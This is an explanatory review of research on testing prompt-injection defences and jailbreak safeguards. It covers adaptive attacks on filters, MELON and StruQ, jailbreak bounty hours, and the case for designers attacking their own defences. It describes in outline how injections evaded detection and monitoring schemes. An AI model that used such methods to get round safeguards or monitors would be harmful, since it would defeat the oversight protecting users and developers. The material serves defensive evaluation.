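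**Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers, separate from the main model, that look for attacks in text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind the filter, the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% against the others. Many successful injections read like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text. PIGuard and Protect AI already blocked so much ordinary text that each roughly halved the number of normal tasks the agent completed.

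Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, then flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. The successful attack redefined the terms of the user's task, so the model still repeated the key. The model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, the untrusted text probably caused it. Even with no information about MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. Once given the design, it soon produced injections that took effect only in the run with the user's real request, and its success rate rose to 95%. Few studies measure so directly how much it helps an attacker to know the defence.

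The table gives the AgentDojo results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the search attack on GPT-5 Mini in the last column.

| Defence | Normal tasks completed (%) | Stored attack succeeds (%) | Search attack succeeds (%) | Median queries to first success | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 | 69 |
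| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 | 71 |

GPT-5 Mini held up better, especially with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe an attack with a larger budget would beat it too, but they did not test this. The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a static test would have rated the undefended model as perfectly secure. The search attack beat that same undefended model in three cases out of four.

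The twelve defences are not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. They did so because such agents can handle only some kinds of task, and because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, since an injection can't change a plan that already exists. If they had included these designs, some of the defences would probably have held.

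### A crowd against a program

To test defences with human attackers, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with 20,000 dollars in prizes. It had 40 challenges covering ten models and five defences, and more than 500 people took part. Competitors saw the user's task and the action they had to trigger, typed in an injection and watched what the agent did. They did not know whether a defence was in place.

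A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used. The prize was $8,000 for first place and $250 for seventh. The shortest successful injection for each challenge earned another $200, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one. Participants therefore had a reason to keep shortening injections that already worked, and many of their later failures may have come from cutting too much.

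Both the competitors and the search program attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Together, the competitors succeeded on all 29, while the program succeeded on 69%. But many people could try each combination, whereas the program searched it only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

A few success rates in the competition's tables are 0.0%, including those for GPT-5 with and without the Protect AI filter. Nasr and colleagues say that competitors defeated every challenge, so these rates may be slightly above zero and were rounded down.

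### Did the defences at least raise the cost?

Nasr and colleagues did not measure effort in working hours, and they don't count a day of computing on a cluster of processors as a real barrier. Judging defences without regard to effort is fair to most of the designers, who had reported attack success rates near zero. It is too strict for defences meant only to make attacks harder, which should be judged by how much effort they add. Nasr and colleagues partly concede this, since they say that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

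On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries with no defence. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching raised this to 14, and PIGuard, the most effective of the seven defences, raised it to 46. On GPT-5 Mini, none of the seven doubled the count, and two lowered it. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the increase, particularly for PIGuard. Even so, most of these defences would add little work for an attacker who has the search program.

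One result from the competition favours a defence. On the task used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without MELON and 0.4% with it. An attacker would need about 28 times as many tries, which could greatly help a provider that closes suspicious accounts. But this was a single task, and MELON made no clear difference with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting. On the task used to test Spotlighting, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% without the defence to 43.7% with it.

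These figures describe running cost $c$. Development effort $D$ is unknown, but the team spread much of it over many targets by using one search program against eight of the twelve defences. The project had 14 authors, who worked in separate groups on the different methods. Breaking only one of these defences might have taken much less work than the whole project, since many successful injections were short pieces of ordinary English.

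### Two smaller re-tests

The other two re-tests from 2025 needed much less equipment. Zhan and colleagues built eight defences themselves and tested them on 100 cases with two small agents, based on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time.

Zhan and colleagues also ran attacks that they had optimised against an undefended agent, which shows how much the adaptation contributed. One defence has a model paraphrase all incoming text, which tends to scramble the odd strings that GCG produces. On the Llama agent, the unadapted attack got through this defence 8% of the time. When they added a second string, optimised to make the paraphraser reproduce the first one intact, the success rate rose to 54%. A trained detector caught 61 of the 100 ordinary injections aimed at the Vicuna agent, but only one of the adapted ones.

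These attackers had full access to the agent, the filters and the prompts, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would not have. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, so a combination might have done better.

Jia and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They found that the designers of StruQ and SecAlign (an earlier relative of Meta-SecAlign) had tested their defences mainly with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. The designers had reported scores of 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign under GCG, on a scale where 1 means the model carries out the injected task perfectly. Jia and colleagues used more varied instructions.

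| Defence and set of tasks | GCG, unadapted | GCG, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, language tasks | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| StruQ, exam questions | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign, language tasks | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| SecAlign, exam questions | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Both defences reserve special tokens to separate instructions from data and delete those tokens from incoming text. The adapted attack used the tokens that the model represents most similarly to the reserved ones. But most of the increase over the published scores came from testing more than one instruction, before any adaptation. The samples were small, with 50 language tasks and 25 exam questions.

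Jia and colleagues found similar problems in other defences. Instruction Hierarchy, which OpenAI had deployed in GPT-4o mini, teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. An existing handwritten attack scored 0.68 against it on the language tasks, close to the 0.71 the model scores when a user asks for such tasks directly. PromptGuard wrongly flagged 89% of harmless texts in the same set. A detector called Attention Tracker ranked attacked and clean texts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, yet missed 69% of the attacks on exam questions because its threshold was badly set. An adaptive attack evaded it every time on those questions.

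Rando and colleagues are right that finding the strongest possible attack on a language model is hard, but finding one good enough to refute these particular claims took a single graphics card or a search of a few dozen queries. The difficulty of perfect evaluation therefore doesn't excuse most of the original tests.

### Re-tests in 2026, and some defences that held

Newer models are harder to attack with older methods. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with a search method on AgentDojo. The search tried at most 120 candidates per run and took about 0.6 hours, whereas GCG took about 1.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor. On a small open model, search succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 23%. GCG worked about as well when random guesses replaced its gradients, which supports Nasr and colleagues' doubts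 about gradients. Against GPT-5, search succeeded only about 5% of the time. But when Hofer and colleagues optimised injections to work across many tasks and repeated the process four times, at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the test cases.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger competition in which all 13 models proved vulnerable. The organisers offered 40,000 dollars in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. An attack counted only if the agent's reply also hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about once in 12 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about once in 200, though Opus failed at least once on 13 of the 37 tasks. The 8,648 successes cost the organisers less than five dollars each in prize money, but that figure is a poor guide to how much time people spent. The success rate stayed roughly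 constant as attempts accumulated, so there was no sign that people were running out of attacks.

The defences that held in 2026 left the final decision to ordinary program code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to revise its attacks over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's code, which inspected each reply before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. It had the narrow job of keeping embedded secrets out of the replies.

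Progent has a harder task, because it must decide which actions an agent may take, and it does this by checking each action against explicit rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that Progent cut the success rate of stored attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. As with the image defences, the adaptive attack's lower success rate probably means that it was weak, since it was a single handwritten template tried on one small model. Narisetty and colleagues say that a stronger, optimised attack has yet to be tried. They also cite results in which CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks under attack than an undefended agent, 77% compared with 84%.

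Some designers have gone back to attacking their own work. *The Model Knows Better*, a 2026 paper on medical systems, reports that its defence only partly worked. An attacker who knew nothing of the defence, but revised the injection after seeing the system's answers, succeeded 54% to 84% of the time without the defence and 27% to 35% with it. Three attacks written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 3% to 14% of the time. Repeated revision helped the attacker more than knowledge of the defence did here, so designers who write a few informed attacks and stop may still overestimate their defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) goes further and trains a new attacker for each defended model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) extends adaptive tests to agents that read web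 pages as images, and refines its attacks for each defence.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, suggests that results also depend heavily on which model does the attacking. It reports that less than 1% of the attacks collected in the Dziemian competition succeed against recent Gemini models, which Kurakin, Karande and colleagues take as a sign that human testing may be close to its limit. But replaying collected attacks is a static evaluation, so the result doesn't show how the same people would do against the new models.

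Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and can make 320 queries in total. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the agents and was also the target, they succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. When any of three weaker Gemini models ran the agents, no attack on Argon succeeded within 150 queries, so a designer who ran only those tests would have missed the vulnerability.

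The requested actions were harmless, such as logging a health reading, so the target had no reason to refuse them as harmful. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Google's separate defences around the Gemini models. An attacker who wanted something harmful from a complete product would probably succeed less often.

They also measured how much an attacker gains from experience. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and Argon running the agents, the success rate within 150 queries was 65% when the agents started each scenario with no record of strategies that had worked before, and 95% when they could add to that record as they went. Much of the work of developing an attack for one scenario therefore carried over to the next.

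## Hours needed to get past safeguards on deployed models

The re-tests of language-model defences counted successes and queries but not working hours. Companies and governments that test commercial chatbots sometimes report hours. They usually time the search for a universal jailbreak, because someone planning a serious attack would need help with many steps and could not easily find a new jailbreak for each. The longest series of such tests concerns Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard Anthropic developed for its Claude models.

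### Two months without a universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that act as filters for a chatbot. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution, and used other language models to generate examples of each.

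Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and told them how the system worked. They had two months to find a single method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if, on a checklist of relevant details, it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. A report could earn up to 15,000 dollars, depending on how many questions the method got the model to answer.

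None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grading by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long replies that picked up points. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs by counting the fixed time intervals in which each person used the system, then calibrated the result against a survey of participants. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which they warn may be too high because it relies on self-reports. The 183 active participants spent about 26 hours each on average. The total therefore combines many fairly short attempts, in which people probably repeated much of each other's work, whereas one team working that long could have built on its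 own discoveries.

The prototype was also too strict to deploy, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the bounty participants had spent their thousands of hours attacking the stricter prototype.

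Two decisions about scoring also affect the result. One report seemed to answer all ten questions, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count it. Excluding it gives a fairer measure of the filter, but a real attacker would still have had the answers. The software developer Simon Willison objected to requiring all ten answers, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason was that people without training need reliable help with nearly every step. In later tests it also counted attacks that answered more than five of eight questions, which partly meets the objection.

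### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past its safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) lists 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of people who passed the first question was also 339, so the participant count probably leaves out those who failed it.

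The system held for five days. Over the next two, four entrants got answers to all eight questions, and one of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another jailbreak borderline universal, partly because the attacker had to supply pieces of the last answer. On the third day, Anthropic had offered 10,000 dollars to the first person to pass every level and 20,000 dollars for the first universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners 55,000 dollars in total.

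Anthropic gave two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

The two results are closer than they look. If participants like these found one universal jailbreak per 4,000 hours on average, 4,720 hours would pass without one about 31% of the time. The challenge also doesn't show how long a successful attack took to develop, because the 3,700 hours include time spent by participants who failed. The winners had at most a week.

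### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four versions of a chatbot safeguard. The last-generation system checked prompts and replies separately, so attackers could disguise a reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The exchange classifier reads both together. The two-stage version runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more compute. In the production version, the first check uses signals from inside the chatbot, which takes almost no extra compute.

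In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight. The table gives computation relative to the last-generation filters.

| Version | Queries from testers | High-risk attacks | Of these, universal | Hours the finders reported | Computation (%) |
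|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average for the universal ones | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 for the universal one | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. It refused only 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial.

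The production version clearly uses less computation, but the evidence that it is more robust is weak. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system. At that rate, the 198,000 queries to the production version would produce none about 32% of the time, so it could have passed this test without being any stronger. Between bounties, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave testers sample questions with their grading checklists. These changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand, which counts in the production version's favour.

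The zero for the two-stage version covers only the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for that version, but that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own specialists attack leading models, often before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two unnamed systems released six months apart. The testers needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. They had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

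On the first system, the tester only had to find and apply a public weakness, so the ten minutes leave out the work of discovering it. On the second, the tester had to invent an attack, and the seven hours include that work. The increase is still useful to the defender because it suggests that the attacks in circulation no longer worked, but it doesn't mean that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder.

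These times also apply to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), head of the institute's attack team, said it took five hours to get past safeguards on biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He added that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes and those from others about five hours. A model can therefore look robust in its system card, the safety document its developer publishes with it, and still produce offensive text for the first users who try.

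Davies also said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone running an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusals and switch off its filters.

The institute's 2026 figures come mainly from OpenAI's system cards and concern safeguards against help with hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration error kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

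OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and expected more testing to find others. OpenAI had added new filters and said it had tested this model's safeguards more intensively than any before. There is no sign in these times that the additions slowed the institute much, though "within hours" is too vague for a firm comparison.

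OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. It didn't report a time for Astra, and the refusal rate doesn't show how long a specialist would need to find a new attack.

### Why two times may not be comparable

A time depends on who the testers were, what help they had, what the clock counted and what ended the search.

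| Test | Testers | Help | What the hours count | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty | 183 active outsiders | Description of the system, one round of feedback | Everybody's work, estimated from logs | Ten answers with half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 members of the public | Automatic grader | Everybody's work | Detailed answers to eight questions |
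| UK institute, biological misuse | Government specialists | Experience from earlier tests | Expert time until an attack worked | Answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's |
| UK institute, GPT-5.6 | Government specialists | Filter decisions and reasoning, exact policy wording | Time to develop an attack | A universal jailbreak for hacking |

Anthropic's totals are in the thousands of hours because they include the work of hundreds of people, most of whom failed. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 27 hours has the opposite bias, because it averages only the four successful searches. The institute's figure of six or seven hours is also for successful searches, but by specialists. It is unclear whether an hour of several people working together counts as one hour or several.

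A count of expert hours can also leave out work done by software. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from 2026, describes four of the institute's experts attacking a chatbot with a custom program that sent it thousands of automated prompts. An expert using such a program can try far more prompts in an hour than one typing them by hand.

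The testers of GPT-5.6 could see whether its filters had flagged an attempt and could read the reasoning behind the decision. An ordinary attacker usually sees only a refusal and has to guess which part of the system caused it. OpenAI gave testers this access to help them find weaknesses faster, so they should have needed less time than an equally skilled outsider would.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much of the model's ability they preserve, which the time to a first success doesn't measure. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two of the attacks that got past the last-generation filters. The model's score fell from the usual 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, however, appeared to leave that model's hacking ability intact.

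A vendor's announcement can be even harder to interpret. AIM Intelligence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) reports that its team got detailed instructions for several chemical and biological weapons "in just 30 minutes following its release". That could mean the attack took half an hour of work or that it succeeded half an hour after launch. Getting instructions for several weapons also differs from using one method to get answers to a fixed set of questions.

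Two careful tests of the same model can disagree. The launch announcement for the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 and 278 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours.

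The most likely explanation is that the leaderboard's testers combined more than 60 publicly known techniques, while the institute's specialists designed attacks using inside information about the filters. OpenAI had also worked to fix the institute's jailbreaks before launch, and the leaderboard came out almost three weeks after the launch. Even at 500 dollars an hour, an eight-hour day of expert work would cost 4,000 dollars, well below the leaderboard's lower bound of 14,200 dollars for random search.

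The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives each jailbreak a score from zero to three for how easy it is to discover and another for how easy it is to use. These roughly correspond to the effort needed to develop the jailbreak and to run it. Two more scores measure how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. The scale would make reports easier to compare, but the scores would still depend on who did the testing.

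### AI help and shared knowledge

Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to develop their attacks, and developers now automate the search on a far larger scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, roughly equivalent to running a thousand A100s, a common AI chip, for a month. It then tested the best jailbreak on a set of hacking tasks. With the filters off, the model completed 83.0% of them using the jailbreak, almost the same as without it. The filters cut this to 10.0%, and after further fixes it fell to zero.

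The zero applies only to that attack. The institute's specialists found other universal jailbreaks in every round, so expert testing was still needed even after a very large automated search. An attacker with far less computing power could still benefit from automation, since one working attack is enough.

OpenAI's private testers have worked on many of its launches and, according to the company, build up knowledge of its models and safeguards over time. When they break a new model's safeguards quickly, they may therefore be relying on months of earlier practice, and they would probably have taken longer without it. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

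A novice can copy a finished attack instead of developing one. The institute's ten-minute result shows how quickly an expert can apply a publicly known weakness, and clear instructions could make it nearly as quick for others. For this reason, Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and public forums.

### How much protection a few hours give

One reading of these results is that layered safeguards now take real effort to break. The best evidence is that systems differ widely under the same test. Four leading models on the leaderboard differed by more than a hundredfold, and the UK institute found that getting past safeguards against biological misuse took hours on some systems and minutes on others. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. It found almost no correlation between a model's general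 ability and its resistance to attack, so the extra effort attackers need is unlikely to be a side effect of better models.

The other reading is that capable people will break any system if they attack it for long enough. The UK institute's record supports this, and OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. The production version of Anthropic's classifiers may be an exception, but bounty hunters also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, which other experts later broke.

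Six hours of expert work is a minor expense for a government or a well-funded criminal group, but needing that work could stop someone who lacks the skill. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to keep dangerous knowledge from non-experts. Whether non-experts can get past them depends less on the hours needed to find a jailbreak than on whether a working one becomes public and how soon Anthropic blocks it.

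Companies may also notice an attack before it succeeds, a possibility these tests mostly left out. Cunningham and colleagues counted about 53,000 queries for every high-risk attack that testers found against the last-generation classifiers, including only testers whose queries the filters had blocked more than 5% of the time. A provider that closes suspicious accounts could make such a search much slower, though an attacker can open new accounts or practise on a similar system. The developer of an open-weight model can't see the queries or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

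## Why authors should attack their own defence, and the objections

Most of the attackers whose hours these tests counted were outsiders working on a finished defence. Under the self-attack norm, designers do part of that work themselves before they publish. The weak version requires them to try some adaptive attack and report the result, while the strong version requires them to try as hard as a motivated outsider would. An afternoon's work can satisfy the weak version, so the effort required depends heavily on which version people mean.

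### How the norm developed

Athalye and colleagues stated the weak form in 2018, after breaking most of one conference's defences. They called an attempt at an adaptive attack a "necessary component of any defense proposal". They compared a final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers hold back until they have finished a model. Designers who change the defence afterwards have to attack the new version, using what they know about it.

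Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked designers to consider which attacks might defeat the finished defence, and then to show that they all fail. He considered any evaluation without this step "fundamentally flawed", even if it followed all his other advice.

Carlini and colleagues repeated this advice almost word for word in 2019 and added a psychological reason for it. People who have worked hard on a defence and seen the standard attacks fail will easily believe that it works. They should then "completely switch their frame of mind" and try as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong. They should imagine an attacker who is "infinitely thorough" and will spend whatever time the best attack requires. No real team can meet that standard, so in practice the strong form means matching a capable outsider who wants to succeed.

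Several of the people who signed this advice had designed defences themselves, so it had support from designers as well as attackers. Nicolas Papernot had led the work on defensive distillation, and Ian Goodfellow had co-designed thermometer encoding. Other researchers had broken both defences. Aleksander Mądry's adversarial training had withstood attacks.

Researchers have since called for adaptive tests of language model defences too. Nasr and colleagues argue that these tests are more important for language models because they are harder to do well. They also ask designers to release defences that people can easily prompt, so that human attackers can test them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which breaks a published jailbreak defence and proposes a replacement, calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models.

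### Why beating old attacks shows nothing

Carlini explained the need for adaptive attacks with a toy cipher. Rot-13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *n*, and anyone can read the message by moving the letters back 13 places. If a designer switches to rot-14, this known attack always produces gibberish, so rot-14 would get a perfect score in a static evaluation. But an attacker who knows about the change can just move the letters back 14 places.

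The designer could continue through the remaining shifts and then try other ways of rearranging the alphabet, of which there are about $4\times10^{26}$. Each new version would defeat the attack on the one before but be just as insecure. Tramèr and colleagues generalised this into an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

Carlini's other reason was that the easier problem, stopping existing attacks, had already been solved many times. By 2018 he had counted more than 200 papers proposing defences, and well over half of the defences worked against these attacks. He also warned against comparing one defence's results on old attacks with another's results on attacks designed for it, which he considered the most common comparison in the literature. If defence A stops 90% of old attacks and defence B stops 10% of attacks designed for it, A is not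 80 points better, because the two figures come from different tests.

The cipher example shows that somebody who knows a defence's design has to attack it, but not that the attacker should be the designer.

### The argument from effort

The case for giving designers the job rests mainly on cost:

1. Many breaks take an expert only hours or days, using tools that already exist.
2. Building a defence takes months.
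3. A false claim costs every later reader and user of the defence.
4. Designers should therefore pay the small cost of a serious attack before others pay the larger cost of a false claim.

**Are breaks really that quick?** There is evidence that they are. Carlini broke the honeypot defence in two and a half hours and what was probably Sabre in one or two. In the 2020 study, known tools were enough to break all thirteen defences. The designers of Circuit Breakers, a language-model defence, had already attacked it by altering the numerical form in which the model receives text. *Revisiting JBShield* cites work by Schwinn and Geisler, who made three changes to that attack, after which it succeeded every time on both released models.

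But it can take years for someone to find the idea behind an attack that then takes only days to work out. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes this happening to SIDH, an encryption protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Thomas Decru was trying to extend the protocol when he began to suspect that his method could be used to attack it. He and Wouter Castryck then came across a theorem from 1997 that applied almost directly, and after that they needed only "one or two days" to work out the attack. It broke the weakest version of SIDH in 62 minutes on a laptop.

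SIDH took either two days or eleven years to break, depending on how the time is counted. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had worked on the mathematics behind the attack, said "shame on me" for not having thought of it. It would be unreasonable to say Jao and De Feo should have spent two more days on testing. The argument from effort works best when a defence fails in a way that researchers have already published, as most of the defences in the 2020 study did.

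Nobody seems to have measured how long a defence takes to build. Carlini wrote in 2020 of someone who had spent six months on one, but he meant this as an illustration. If six months is about right, that is around 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week, and another week spent on attacks would add about 4%. Designers also start with working code, which outsiders often have to rebuild.

A false claim about a defence harms readers, who compare their own results with an inflated number or build on an idea that doesn't work. How much it harms users depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, distinguishes flaws that developers can patch from those they can't. A company can fix a hole in its website for everyone at once, but an update to Glaze can't protect pictures already online. Carlini compares this to a break of a standard cipher, which would let anyone who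 had kept old encrypted files read them.

Designers have the strongest reason to attack their own work first for defences like Glaze and for open-weight language models, because the harm can be prevented completely only before anyone relies on them. The reason is weaker for most image defences. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen they broke, so the false claims about those defences mainly wasted other researchers' time.

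Designers usually get less done in an hour of attacking than an expert does, because few of them have Carlini's long list of past failures to check a new defence against. If a newcomer needs ten times as long, a break that took an expert two and a half hours would take 25 hours, which is still little compared with six months.

A newcomer may also stop too early because they don't recognise that their attack is faulty. One detector in the 2020 study flags an image if random noise changes the classifier's answer too much, or if PGD needs too many steps to change it. Its designers attacked it using a sum of four losses and their own version of PGD, which left out the usual step of keeping only the sign of each slope. Their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and more than 32% with another. Tramèr and colleagues knew that these two losses normally give results within a few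 percentage points of each other, so they suspected a fault and read the code. Their own, simpler attack made an image that the classifier confidently got wrong, then moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy to zero on small photographs, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

Designers without this experience can ask a practised attacker to join the project or to spend a few days on the defence before publication. They can also learn from complete records of attacks. In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2020) explained that he published his honeypot session because readers learned little about how to find breaks from the short papers he usually wrote about them.

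### What it means to survive an attack

A simple calculation shows how much designers learn when their own attack fails. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that 90% of proposed defences are unsound and that the chance of a flaw going unnoticed through $t$ hours of attack is $e^{-t/8}$, which means that finding one takes eight hours on average. A sound defence always survives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a defence is unsound even though it survived is

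$$P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{survived }t\text{ hours})=\frac{0.9\,e^{-t/8}}{0.9\,e^{-t/8}+0.1}.$$

Suppose instead that half of all flaws are ones the designers would never find, however long they looked. The term $e^{-t/8}$ then becomes $0.5+0.5\,e^{-t/8}$.

| Hours of attack survived | Still unsound, if designers can find any flaw (%) | Still unsound, if they are blind to half (%) |
|---|---|---|
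| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 88 | 89 |
| 16 | 55 | 84 |
| 40 | 6 | 82 |

The middle column shows why effort matters. Two hours of failed attacks provide almost no evidence that a defence is sound, while 40 hours provide strong evidence, yet a paper could describe either as "we tried an adaptive attack and it failed". Speed also matters. If the designers work ten times more slowly, 16 hours of failed attacks leave an 88% chance that the defence is unsound.

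The last column shows why designers can't replace outsiders. Even with unlimited time, the designers could not get the figure below about 82%. But if someone without their blind spots attacked for 16 hours after the designers had spent 40, it would fall to 38%.

Self-attack is still useful to designers with blind spots, because it keeps them from publishing some false claims. Of 100 proposed defences, 90 would be unsound, and designers blind to half of all flaws would catch 39 of those by spending up to 16 hours attacking each defence. That is at most 1,600 hours in total, or about 41 hours for each false claim they avoid publishing.

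The formula assumes that every hour of searching is equally productive and that nobody repairs the defence during the search. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client with no training in cryptography who brought Schneier's company an encryption algorithm and repaired it after each break. The company broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract specified, and the client left satisfied.

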